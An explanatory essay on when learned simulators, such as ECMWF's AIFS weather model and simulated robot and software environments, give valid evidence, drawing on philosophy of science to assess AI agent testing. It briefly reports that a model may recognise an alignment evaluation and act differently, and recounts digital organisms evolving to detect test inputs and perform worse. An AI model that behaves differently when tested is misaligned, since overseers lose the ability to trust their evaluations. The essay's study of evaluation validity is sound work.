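# When a learned model of the world can serve as evidence about the world

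## What is a learned simulator, and what does it mean for its output to be evidence?

A learned simulator is a computer model, fitted to recorded data, that generates what would happen next, given a situation and an action. Weather services use such models to make forecasts. AI developers increasingly use them for testing. They place an AI system in a model-generated environment, watch what the system does, and infer what it would do in reality. The models can look very different, as three cases show.

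The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned weather model called AIFS in daily operation since 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's basic step, which computes the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago. The definition needs no action here because nobody acts on the weather.

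A video model can do something similar for a robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) further trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's text-to-video generator, on recordings of robots handling objects. The adapted model takes the current view from four cameras around a two-armed robot and the poses the arms are about to take, and generates the video the cameras would record next. The robot's policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, receives this video as input and picks the next movements. Human raters then mark the eight-second clip as a success or a failure. The team can also edit a hazard such as a knife into the opening image to see how the policy handles it without putting anyone at risk.

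Language models can simulate the software environments that agents work in. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained one to produce what a tool would have returned to an agent, such as the text a Linux terminal prints after a command or the next screen of a phone app. A tester can set conditions in advance, for instance that the disk has only 2 GB free, and an installation should then fail with the right error message. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test agents in 100 job scenarios, including emergency triage and customs processing, where outsiders have no real system to test on. A language model can also play the human the agent serves, in which case it is called a user simulator.

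In the robot and software cases, the simulator models an agent's surroundings and takes the agent's actions as input, which makes it a world model. The agent being tested is the same network that would control the real robot or type into the real terminal. The simulator generates only the agent's surroundings.

### From recordings to rollouts

The usual recipe is simple to state. Builders collect recorded sequences, cut them at some point, and have the model predict the next entry. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions lie close to the record. For AIFS the main record is ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather, for the years 1979 to 2022. For Qwen-AgentWorld it is more than ten million trajectories, that is, sequences of agents' actions and the software's responses. Written out, a world model with parameters θ supplies a probability distribution

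p_θ(o_{t+1} | o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t, a_t),

where o_t is what the agent observes at step t and a_t is what it does.

But the record a model learns from can omit changes in the world. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes a computer's state but may print nothing. A model that learned from printed output has to infer from the history that the file is gone in order to predict that a later command to open it will fail. A record can also include another model's output, as ERA5 does. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the usual estimate of the atmosphere's state blends readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short-range forecast, so AIFS has learned in part from the output of an older, physics-based model. ECMWF is now testing AI-DOP, a system that forecasts directly from observations.

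Hu and colleagues give a general-purpose language model a written description of the tools, the rules and the starting state, without any recordings of the real workplace. They rely on what the model learned in its general training, so the choice of model matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of tasks as an agent, the most of any model, but produced the poorest simulations.

To predict more than one step ahead, a simulator has to start each new step from the output of the last. In a rollout, the simulator takes turns with an agent. AIFS, which has no agent, forecasts ten days ahead in forty steps, which take about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. Errors can grow along the way. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves the word "simulator" for models whose rollouts stay coherent over many steps, respond sensibly to changed actions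 and obey the laws of their domain, which accuracy over one step does not guarantee.

*PAN 2* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its video world model carried out 75.1% of individual steps correctly, but only 34.0% of plans with every step correct. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a forty-step rollout without error only 67% of the time, if errors are independent. To counter this, ECMWF gives AIFS a second round of training in which it starts from its own predictions, up to twelve steps in a row, so that it learns to forecast from slightly wrong inputs.

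### How it differs from a simulation built on equations

Most simulations in science start from a theory instead. On the narrow definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a computer simulation is a program that works out, step by step, the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model. For weather, the model consists of equations for the motion of the atmosphere. Programmers divide the air into cells and time into short intervals, and the computer calculates new values for each cell at each interval. Processes smaller than a cell, such as cloud formation, need simplified stand-ins that are not part of the theory, but the equations can still rule out some results.

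A learned simulator can produce physically impossible output unless its builders prevent it. An earlier version of AIFS forecast negative rain. It also forecast more convective rain than total rain, even though convective rain is part of the total. Moldovan and colleagues fixed both faults with a final layer that sets negative values to zero and computes convective rain as a fraction of total rain. The precipitation forecasts also became more accurate. But the fix covers only the faults that somebody had noticed, and it does not enforce conservation of mass or energy.

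A learned simulator also differs from equations of motion in having, at least in principle, a boundary where the historical record ends. Its training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data its builders fitted it to, and using it outside that range, for example to forecast a heatwave hotter than any since 1979, is extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the weather of 2022, comparing four AI systems that forecast a spread of possible outcomes with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. Despite having to extrapolate, the AI systems did better on record heat and record cold at almost every lead time, partly because the physics-based system predicted extreme heat records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

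*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about heat, but does not rule out that the models have limits beyond their training distribution. A local record may also be less novel than it sounds, because a temperature unprecedented in one place can be ordinary in another. Extrapolation is therefore a reason to check a model, but it does not prove that the model fails.

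### Checking a simulator, and checking a test

A model's target is the part of the real world that its users want to learn about, such as the atmosphere for AIFS or a real Linux computer for a simulated terminal. Engineers divide the checking of a model into verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program's output is close to the true solution of the equations it is supposed to solve. A common test is to make the grid finer and see whether the results converge. A learned simulator has no such equations, so there is little to verify beyond bugs in the code, and nearly all the checking is validation, which means comparing the model's output with observations of its target. *WorldGym* (2025) did this before using its video model to judge robot policies. It gave the model the action sequences from real-robot videos and measured how well the generated videos agreed with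 the real ones. How closely a model's output must agree with observations depends on what the model is for.

A test run in a well-validated simulator can still mislead, because its result may lack external validity, the degree to which what is true of the system studied is also true of the system of interest. Laboratory experiments face this problem too. Whether or not a simulation counts as an experiment, showing that its result applies to the system of interest takes what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "an argument of some substance".

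The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how a simulation can fail as evidence. Alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, imitate real deployment and are useful only if behaviour in the imitation is indicative of behaviour in similar real situations. If the model recognises the test and acts on that knowledge, its behaviour may no longer be indicative, even if every file and message in the scene is accurate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is about trials with human users, but its advice also applies here. A single study provides evidence about one specific configuration, and researchers should state how far beyond it they mean the findings to hold.

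### When a result counts as evidence

Suppose a rollout shows an agent deleting a customer's records to free disk space. Is this evidence that the agent would do so in reality? On one standard account, a result E supports a hypothesis H over its denial only if E is likelier when H is true than when H is false:

P(E | H) > P(E | not-H).

The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* points out that the absolute size of the probabilities is irrelevant. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.04 give the same support as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4.

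Let H be the hypothesis that the agent would delete the records if it met this situation on a real server, and let E be a deletion in the simulated test. Suppose E has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. Ordinary flaws in the simulation can keep these probabilities from being 1 and 0. The simulated server may lack a detail that would prompt the agent to delete the records. It may also wrongly report that a backup exists, which makes deletion look harmless to an agent that would not delete the records on a real server.

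Before the test, a developer puts the probability of H at 0.20. Of 100 agents like this one, 20 would delete the records in reality and 80 would not. The test shows a deletion for 16 of the 20 and for 32 of the 80, so a deletion in the test points to a truly unsafe agent in 16 cases out of 48:

P(H | E) = (0.8 × 0.20) / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 0.33.

The alarming result raised the developer's probability estimate from 20% to about 33%. If the test had shown no deletion, the estimate would have fallen to about 8%.

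If both probabilities are 0.8, the test shows a deletion for 16 of the 20 unsafe agents and 64 of the 80 safe ones. Of the 80 agents that show a deletion, 16 are unsafe, so the probability that such an agent is unsafe is 0.20, the same as before the test. The result is therefore no evidence about whether the agent is safe, however realistic the scene. For example, a video model could render lighting perfectly but make cups tip over at the lightest touch, so that careful and careless policies both caused spills. A plain text terminal could provide much better evidence if safe and unsafe agents behaved differently in it. The Gemini Robotics Team found a milder version of this problem. Its video model predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved, so the real robot would have avoided at least some of the failures in the video.

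Repeating the test adds little evidence if the false report of a backup is a fixed fault of the simulator, because the fault recurs in every run. Ten results, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply to a ratio of 1,024 only if they were independent.

Classical statisticians in the tradition of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson reject this account of evidence, as does *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a post on the Error Statistics blog. The philosopher of science Wendy Parker has proposed a stricter standard for simulations, based on Deborah Mayo's work on severe tests. Her standard is that a result supports a hypothesis only if the simulation would have been unlikely to give that result if the hypothesis were false. A false-alarm probability of 0.4 fails that standard, but the result still counts as weak support on the likelihood account. The disagreement matters less here because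 both standards require some idea of how often the simulator shows the act for agents that would never commit it.

Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, also argues that simulation results are higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence about the hypothesis has been collected. For a learned simulator, that other evidence would most naturally be the recordings. But the recordings show what the surroundings did in the past, and they usually don't include a new agent's behaviour. The probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 don't appear in a rollout either, because they describe how behaviour in the simulator relates to behaviour in reality. A developer who has seen only the simulated behaviour can't calculate them.

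## Is running a simulation a kind of experiment?

A developer who has seen an agent delete records in a simulated test still needs a reason to think the result applies to a real server. People tend to accept more readily that the results of a laboratory experiment apply outside the laboratory. If running a simulation were a kind of experiment, its results might deserve the same trust. Scientists often talk as if it were, calling their simulations "numerical experiments" and the output "data".

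The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims in this debate. The identity thesis is that computer simulations are literally experiments. The weak version of the epistemological dependence thesis is that, if this were true, it would be a good reason to think that simulations can justify belief in a hypothesis. In stronger versions, it would be the best reason, or the only one. A philosopher can accept either thesis and reject the other. But someone who accepts the strongest version and denies that simulations are experiments has no reason to believe the results of simulations, including weather forecasts.

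### Arguments for identity

In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2008) imagines two physicists who study how a shock wave travels through a fluid. One has a device for producing the shock and a tank of fluid containing gas bubbles. The other has a computer program that she wrote starting from the equations of fluid dynamics. Both vary the speeds and densities and search the resulting images for patterns. Is the second physicist experimenting too?

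Whether running a simulation is a kind of experiment depends on what an experiment is. Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, sets three conditions for experimenting on a system: a person must intervene on it, observe it, and do both mainly to learn how it reacts. A potter meets the first two but normally not the third, because she watches the clay to make a pot. The experimenter must also observe the same system she intervened on. For the second physicist, that system could be the computer or the fluid it represents.

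Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that people who run simulations are experimenting on a computer. In her view, an experiment consists of intervening on a system and observing it. A programmed computer is a physical system, and people who run simulations set its starting state and observe what it then does. This would explain why they worry about hardware faults. But a physicist who simulates a fluid still has to show that the computer resembles the fluid in the relevant respects. Parker accepts this, and points out that a physicist who uses a tank has to show the same for her tank.

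Beisbart doubts that scientists who run simulations observe the computer. A scientist who reads "1.2" on a printout learns the simulated surface temperature of a star, in some unit, and usually doesn't know what the processor was doing. If a network assigned her job to a machine at random, she doesn't even know which computer she supposedly observed. Beisbart regards the computer as an instrument, which can fail without being the thing under study. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2008), in *Computer simulations as experiments*, argue that a simulation yields information about its target because of what the computer's states represent. They too reject the physical machine as the explanation.

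In 2001, Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe made the bolder argument that a valid simulation is an experiment on the target system itself, and that this is why it can justify belief. They defined a simulation as valid when certain formal relations hold between a base model, the physical system it describes and the computer that runs the algorithm. The computer then works, they argued, as an instrument for probing the real system, and scientists get data under controlled conditions, as in a laboratory. The argument supports both theses, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any real simulation meets the conditions, because simulations idealise and approximate almost everywhere. A learned simulator usually has no separate base model, so it is hard even to state the conditions for it.

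Margaret Morrison started with physics experiments rather than simulations. After a detector records something, much of the remaining work consists of feeding values into models, varying parameters and comparing the results. Simulation consists of the same activities. If these activities can't teach us about the world, neither can a good deal of particle physics, and few people would accept that conclusion.

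Her argument shows that working with models is a legitimate part of experimental work, but not that an experiment can do without the detector. Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, replies that the target helps determine the outcome of a measurement, even when the measuring device presupposes a model of the target. In a simulation, the model alone determines the outcome.

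### Arguments against identity

Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch, who wrote a textbook on simulation in the social sciences, raise the simplest objection. They argue that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, such as the chemicals in a flask, while a simulator manipulates a model of it. Winsberg replies that most experimenters don't control the object of interest either. If both of his physicists really want to understand jets of gas near black holes, the tank is a stand-in, just like the computer. Mendel similarly grew peas to learn about heredity in general, including in humans.

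Arnold keeps a weaker version of the objection. He argues that some experiments operate directly on their target and no simulation does, which is enough to distinguish simulation from experiment. But he concedes that this gives an experiment no advantage over a simulation when the experiment also works on a stand-in.

Francesco Guala, following Herbert Simon, tried to explain why a tank is a better kind of stand-in than a computer simulation. He argued that in an experiment the object and the target share their material, so the same causes operate in both. The tank, for example, contains a real fluid with real viscosity. A simulation shares only an abstract form with its target, since the computer is made of silicon and wire. Mary Morgan further concluded that this shared material lets experiments support stronger inferences than simulations do.

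Winsberg finds two faults in this definition. Engineers use silicon computers to simulate silicon chips, but the shared material is irrelevant, since a gallium arsenide computer would do just as well. The definition also makes every experiment a success. Galileo wanted to show how things fall on a rotating Earth by dropping a weight from the mast of a moving ship. A critic who doubted that the same causes were at work on the ship and on the Earth would have had to say that Galileo's test was not an experiment, when he really thought it was an experiment with little bearing on the Earth.

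Morgan also argued that an experiment can confound researchers, while a model can only surprise them. An economist who builds a model knows what went into it, so she can trace even an unexpected result back to her own assumptions. But people in an economic experiment can behave in ways that economists can't explain.

Beisbart argues that we can learn how a system reacts only if the assumptions we need to set up the test don't already imply the result. In a simulation they do, because the program and its inputs fix the output. He calls this over-control. In the 1880s Michelson and Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium physicists then believed light travelled through. To simulate their experiment, a programmer would have had to assume either that the Earth moves relative to the ether or that it doesn't, and the result would have followed from that choice. Random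 numbers in the program don't avoid this problem, because scientists try to keep the effect of the randomness too small to change the results they care about.

A simulation can still give us new knowledge. Arnold distinguishes this from new empirical data, which somebody must have gathered from the world and which our earlier knowledge must not already contain or imply. His example is a simulation of hydrogen atoms tunnelling through energy barriers at the temperatures of outer space, at which the process is too slow to measure in a laboratory. The simulation gave chemists a reason to believe that tunnelling helps to enrich space with molecular hydrogen. That was new knowledge, but it followed from quantum mechanics and the modelling assumptions. Arnold worries that researchers who think of their simulations as experiments are likely to underestimate how much they need to check them against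 observations.

The over-control argument seems the strongest of these objections, because it holds even though experimenters also use stand-ins. It applies to learned simulators with one adjustment. Their output follows from the fitted parameters, the inputs and any random numbers. The parameters, in turn, follow from the recordings and the builders' choices about the network and its training. The output can still combine recorded patterns in ways nobody foresaw.

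### Where a simulation's authority comes from

Even if simulations were experiments, that might not be what justifies belief in their results. Beisbart imagines a mathematical genius who can carry out any algorithm within milliseconds and makes the same kinds of mistakes as a computer. Scientists could use her answers for exactly the same purposes as a simulation's output, and would have the same worries about them. Yet her calculation is not an experiment on a computer or on the target. Whatever justifies believing her answers must also be enough to justify believing the computer's. The strongest version of the dependence thesis therefore fails, and it is hard to see what the weaker versions would still explain.

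Beisbart had earlier offered a positive account in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (Beisbart, 2012), where he argues that running a simulation carries out an argument. The premises describe the starting state and how the system changes, and the conclusion describes a later state. The result is justified if the premises are true and support the conclusion. He even holds that the scientist and the computer reason through the argument together, much as a person and a pocket calculator multiply two numbers. This last claim relies on a contested theory of the mind, but the claim that a simulation carries out an argument doesn't.

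One premise of a forecast from AIFS, the learned weather model, would be the estimated state of the atmosphere this morning. Another would be that the fitted network turns such states into approximately correct later ones. Nobody can derive the second premise from the laws of physics, so it needs other support, and calling the forecast an experiment would not provide it.

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, attacks the weaker claim that experiments are generally the better method, on both of the grounds that Morgan gave. (Emily Parke and Wendy Parker are different philosophers.) Parke's main example is an experiment by Richard Lenski's group, which in 1988 founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and left them to evolve in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, mutation rates in three of the populations had risen about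 a hundredfold. Biologists inferred that the same mechanism might raise mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and in *Salmonella*. The shared material matters here because the bacteria in the flasks are close relatives of the ones outside.

Biologists drew a second inference from the same flasks. In one population, the average cell size had stayed level for 300 generations, risen by more than 25% over the next 100, and then levelled off again. They suggested that rare beneficial mutations could explain similar jumps in the fossil record. This inference relies on the fossil species having lived in a constant environment and having had few beneficial mutations, not on what they were made of. So the same experiment can support one conclusion through shared material and another without it, and we can't judge how good either inference is just by knowing that it came from an experiment.

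Parke describes a surprising result from Avida, a program in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for computing time. Researchers wanted a population that could not adapt, so they ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed those with beneficial mutations. The population kept adapting because the organisms had evolved to detect the inputs used in the test and perform worse there. The researchers had not deliberately programmed this behaviour, and it defeated the design of their study.

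Adrian Currie has defended Morgan by restating her point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the surprise she had in mind comes from bringing theory into contact with the world, and is a form of progress in knowledge whatever the researcher feels. This answers Parke's complaint that a researcher's state of mind is a poor basis for classifying methods. It also excludes the Avida case, because what the researchers learned there was about Avida. But Currie's version shows only that experiments can do something simulations can't. Parke's main point was that it doesn't follow that an experiment answers every question better.

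She grants that experiments usually have the advantage where we know little. For example, a trial in mice or human volunteers is better than a simulated body for finding out what a new combination of drugs does. But chemists know enough about routine swaps of atoms for a calculation of the resulting bond angle to be as good as an experiment.

Winsberg also looks to prior knowledge, and thinks the two methods differ in the kind researchers use to argue from the object to the target. The physicist with the tank can appeal to what its fluid has in common with a gas jet, while the physicist with the computer has to defend her equations and her algorithm. Arnold thinks this reflects a deeper difference, because the two would need the same justification if both gathered new data. We can assess an AI test without choosing between these views. For an agent in a learned world, we can ask both which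 parts of the result came from observing something real, as Arnold does, and what we need to know to carry the result over to the target, as Winsberg does.

### A real agent in simulated surroundings

When a developer runs an agent against a simulated server, only the server is a model. The developer intervenes on the agent by choosing what it sees, observes what it does, and wants to know how it reacts. All three of Beisbart's conditions hold, so the run is an experiment on the agent under simulated conditions. Economists have long run similar experiments. Edward Chamberlin and Vernon Smith set up artificial markets in classrooms and watched how real people behaved in them, to understand markets outside the classroom.

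Beisbart's treatment of a similar case suggests that the over-control argument doesn't apply to the agent, even though the agent is a program whose parameters, inputs and any random numbers together imply its actions. An experimenter may know the equations that govern a fluid but be unable to solve them, so she runs the experiment to see what happens. The result is not over-controlled, because she didn't need the equations to run the experiment. Similarly, a developer can run the agent without assuming anything about what its parameters will make it do. Because she runs the agent itself, there is no risk of misrepresenting it, as there is with a simulated server that stands in for real ones.

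The two sources of a result can be written separately. With π for the agent's policy and p_θ for the simulator, the probability of a particular run is

P(run) = p(o_0) × ∏_t π(a_t | o_0, a_0, …, o_t) × p_θ(o_{t+1} | o_0, a_0, …, o_t, a_t),

where p(o_0) is the probability of the opening scene and the product runs over all the steps. On a real server the true probabilities of its responses would take the place of p_θ, while π would stay the same. Every action in the test is a fresh observation of π. The responses in between come from p_θ, and so from the recordings and the builders' choices.

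Suppose the agent that deletes a customer's records to free disk space is run 1,000 times, and the simulated server reports a backup in 900 of those runs. The agent deletes the records in 720 of the 900 runs with a backup and in 10 of the 100 runs without one. These deletion rates, 80% and 10%, are new information about the agent. The 90% backup rate comes from the simulator, so it is not new information about real servers, and no number of further runs would change that.

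The overall deletion rate of 73% mixes the two. If only 20% of real servers had a backup, and nothing else differed, the same agent would delete the records in

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

of cases. A developer who reported the 73% as a measurement of the agent would be making the mistake that Arnold fears, because part of that figure describes the simulator and still needs checking against real servers.

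Arnold has a rule for methods that combine measurement with heavy computation. He counts magnetic resonance imaging as measurement because the picture a computer makes from the scanner's signals shows the same body that the signals came from. By that rule, a statement about how the agent responded to certain inputs is a measurement, while a statement about what would happen on a customer's server is a prediction based on that measurement and a model.

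Guala's point about shared material has an odd consequence for agents, because simulated inputs can be the same kind of thing as real ones. An agent that works in a terminal receives text from either a simulator or a real machine, and a robot's policy receives arrays of pixels in either case. If a line of simulated text and everything before it are identical to the real text, the agent can't tell the two situations apart. Its input can therefore be the real thing even though no real disk or cup produced it. The simulator may still send different inputs than the real system would, or send them in a different order.

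This division of labour also fits Parke's advice to experiment where knowledge is thin. Developers simulate the Linux terminal, whose response to common commands they know well, and run the real agent, whose next action they know much less about.

### When the agent is simulated too

Suppose instead that the developer can't run the agent, perhaps because it belongs to a competitor, and trains a second network to imitate it from logs of its past actions. A fitted approximation then replaces the policy π in the formula, and no part of the run is an observation of the agent. If the imitation deletes the records, that result follows from two sets of recordings and the assumptions made in fitting the networks to them. The result may be correct and useful, like the one about hydrogen in space. But if the agent has a habit that left no trace in the logs, the imitation would reproduce it only by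 luck.

Testing an earlier version of the agent, or the same network with different instructions, is an intermediate case. Something real reacts, so the test is an experiment, but on a stand-in, as when researchers give a drug to mice. The developer then has to defend two inferences, one from the simulated surroundings to the real ones and one from the tested agent to the deployed one.

A single run with a user simulator can be both an experiment and a simulation. A shop might test its customer-service agent on complaints written by a language model. If the shop wants to know whether the agent offers refunds it has no authority to give, the run is an experiment, because the shop is observing the real agent. If the shop wants to know whether its customers will calm down, the run is a simulation, because a model wrote the customers' replies. Winsberg notes that on Guala's account "experiment"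 describes a relation between an object and a target, so the same run can be an experiment with respect to one target and a simulation with respect to another. A single success rate for these conversations doesn't separate the experimental result from the simulated one, because it depends on both what the agent wrote and how the simulated customer reacted.

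## What has to be shown about a model before its results are believed?

A shop that tests its customer-service agent on simulated complaints has to check the simulated customers against real ones, most naturally by seeing whether the simulator reproduces past conversations. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that such agreement proves less than people tend to think. Its examples were models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which engineers were using to assess a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

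### Why a good fit to the past is not enough

An accurate model would fit the observations, but a wrong model can fit them too, so a good fit doesn't establish that a model is accurate. Suppose a colleague says that she will stay home and revise her paper if it rains tomorrow. Finding her at home the next day doesn't prove that it is raining, since she may have decided to work on the paper anyway. Two faults in one model can also cancel out, often without anybody being able to tell. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can support a model, especially if they are numerous and varied, but they hold that the support is always partial.

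Oreskes and colleagues also criticise a common routine in hydrology. Modellers tune a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. The model usually does badly on the test, so they adjust it until it fits the second part too, and then describe it as verified. By then they have used the second part for tuning as well. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". Builders of learned simulators run the same risk with recordings they hold back from training. Each time they change the model in response to its score on those recordings, the score becomes a weaker test.

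Even a model that was fitted honestly may become inaccurate, because an error too small to matter over the years on record can grow over a longer period, and the system itself can change. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies in which hydrologists compared the predictions of models that had passed validation with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately. In several cases the modellers had tuned them on records too short to cover the natural range of conditions. Five studies is a small sample, but a learned simulator fitted to a few months of logs could fail for the same reason.

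Oreskes and colleagues would drop the words "verified" and "validated" because these words make a matter of degree sound like a pass or a fail. Their criticism still allows validation that only means comparing output with observations, as long as nobody treats a good match as proof that the model is right. Where public safety is at stake, they think the modeller must show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends.

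### Testing a claim about the model instead

Wendy Parker shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that talk of confirming a model encourages it. She points out in *Model Evaluation* (2020) that scientists usually know from the outset that a model is false in some respects. ECMWF's weather model AIFS, for example, does not enforce conservation of mass, so it makes little sense to collect evidence that AIFS is a true description of the atmosphere. Talk of confirmation can also do harm, because people who think that a good fit has confirmed the whole model will trust its other results, including ones that its simplifications have distorted. This seems to be the "confidence creep" Parker warned of in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models* (2017).

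She proposes testing the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard illustrate the idea with a subway map in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making* (2024). It doesn't matter that the real Broadway line isn't orange. But if the map showed two nearby stations as a single dot, passengers would try to change trains where they can't, which is the mistake the map is meant to prevent.

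Parker defines adequacy in two ways:

- A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
- A model is adequate in a context of use if using it on occasions of that type would be very likely to achieve the purpose.

Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the right answer. By the first definition, her model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often give her wrong answers about other changes. For the second definition, Parker imagines forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center who want to predict whether a storm will push the sea above hazardous levels at certain places within 48 hours. Their model is adequate if they would nearly always get this right using it. One correct forecast could be luck, but a model that would nearly always give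 correct forecasts presumably has features that explain its success. Anyone who plans to rely on a model repeatedly needs it to be adequate in the second sense.

The second definition can be written as

Pr(G achieved | M used on target T, by users U, with method W, in circumstances B) ≥ 1 − ε,

where M is the model, G is the goal and ε is the failure rate that the users can accept. Parker sets no value for it, since the required reliability depends on what is at stake. Adequacy therefore depends on five things: target, user, method, circumstances and goal. A model can represent its target well and still fail because of one of the others. Its equations may be too complicated for the people who need an explanation from them. It may also contain a simplification that amplifies the errors forecasters usually make in estimating the starting state, in which case the same model could succeed with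 a better method of estimating it.

Parker's verdict against an accurate model whose users make mistakes applies only to that use of the model. She says this in reply to the possible objection that it is unfair to blame the model for those mistakes, and adds that the remedy may be to improve the method. She argues that other features can matter as much as accuracy in practice. For instance, researchers planning flood protection and water supply in the Rhine delta needed a model fast enough to try out many policies, and a more detailed but slower one might have served them worse.

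### Four kinds of support

How a model is built can be evidence of whether it is adequate. A climate model whose ocean has no internal currents can't be used to predict how those currents will change. A learned simulator's parameters are hard to read, so inspecting it reveals less, but the recordings it was trained on can still reveal a gap. If none of them shows a server with a full disk, a tester has reason to doubt the simulator's predictions about one.

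Testing a model's parts provides a second kind of support for its results. Engineers in some fields decide beforehand how well each part must perform, for instance by requiring a certain quantity to stay within 5% of its observed value. In a simulated workplace, the parts might be the file system, the simulated customer and the program that grades the agent's work.

The most straightforward evidence comes from testing the model directly on a sample of the uses the evaluator cares about. To find out whether a model predicts the output of certain wind turbines accurately enough, she compares its predictions with the actual output on a number of occasions. The result is stronger evidence if the sample is large and random rather than a set of easy cases. Some models have to be evaluated without such a test, such as a model of the fallout from a nuclear reactor breach, which should be evaluated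 before any breach happens.

The alternative is to test the model indirectly, on other uses. The reactor's modellers could simulate how other materials spread in places where people have measured that spread. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there only weakly supports using the model for the reactor. Some of the Yucca Mountain modellers considered tests unrelated to the regulations a waste of resources. Oreskes and colleagues disagree, because success in varied conditions supports the basic picture behind a model and failure helps to show its limits. Parker's account allows such tests but requires an argument connecting each one to the model's purpose.

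It is less clear how to combine all this into a judgment that a model is fit for use. The Rhine team answered yes to every question on a list about their model's design and performance, and concluded that it was fit for use. Parker notes that they never explained why those answers together were enough. She offers no general rule either, and leaves open how far theories of evidence could supply one.

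### Errors that cancel

Checking a model piece by piece can mislead because a fault in one part may offset a fault in another. Suppose a shop's agent resolves 60% of real complaints. In testing, it resolves 75% because the simulated customers are too patient, a fault that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes as common in language models that play users. But the automatic grader is too strict and recognises only four in five of those successes, so the test reports 0.8 × 75% = 60%, the same as the real rate.

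An inspector who examined the parts separately would reject both, although together they give the correct figure for this agent. If she replaced only one of them, the estimate would get worse: the test would give 75% with a new grader, or 48% with new customers. Parker therefore argues that a large error in one component isn't always evidence against the whole model, because something else in the model, or in the way people use it, may reliably correct the error. Weather services, for example, correct known biases in a model's forecasts after the model has run.

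An inspector who looked only at the total would make the opposite mistake. Suppose a second agent works so quickly that customers' patience doesn't matter, and it resolves 70% of complaints with both real and simulated customers. The strict grader lowers its score to 56%. The test then ranks it below the first agent, although it does better with real customers, because the errors from patience and strict grading cancel only for an agent that benefits from patience.

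Comparing both a model's parts and its total with observations can show how the model gets the right answer, and so when it is likely to fail. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) similarly calls for audits of the mechanisms inside simulated societies, and treats an overall correlation with human data as insufficient evidence.

### Does the standard ask too much?

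Parker's standard can be hard to meet. In a later handbook chapter, also called *Model Evaluation* (2024), she lists obstacles such as scarce observations and opaque models, and accepts that evaluators sometimes can't reach a confident conclusion. Joel Katzav thinks this is normal for climate models. *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025) restates his argument that to know what a model's past successes imply about an uncertain prediction, we would have to know how the model's flaws affect that prediction. But models are our main tool for making quantitative judgements about the climate, so we would have to rely on the same models we were trying to assess.

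Katzav recommends a more modest question, which is whether a result is a real possibility. Roughly, this means that we have no good reason to think it couldn't happen. Possibilities behave differently from probabilities. In the formal theory that he discusses, the possibility of "A or B" is simply the larger of the two values:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)).

If one model establishes that an outcome is fully possible, nine more models with the same result add nothing. If the results were read as probabilities, the nine might make the outcome seem more likely, even if all ten models shared the same fault.

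In *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*, Dethier (2023) objects that false assumptions don't in themselves make a model unreliable, so critics have to identify particular reasons for distrust in each case. Katzav answers that he objects because we typically have no reliable way to work out how false assumptions affect the predictions, not because the assumptions are false.

Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose. If we can't tell whether a model is adequate for predicting something, we can ask whether it is adequate for an easier goal that still interests us. This preserves her view as a general account, but it concedes most of Katzav's point about climate models. The circularity he describes is often easier to avoid with a simulated server, because a tester can type the same command into a real one. The problem remains where the real test would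 be too dangerous or take too long.

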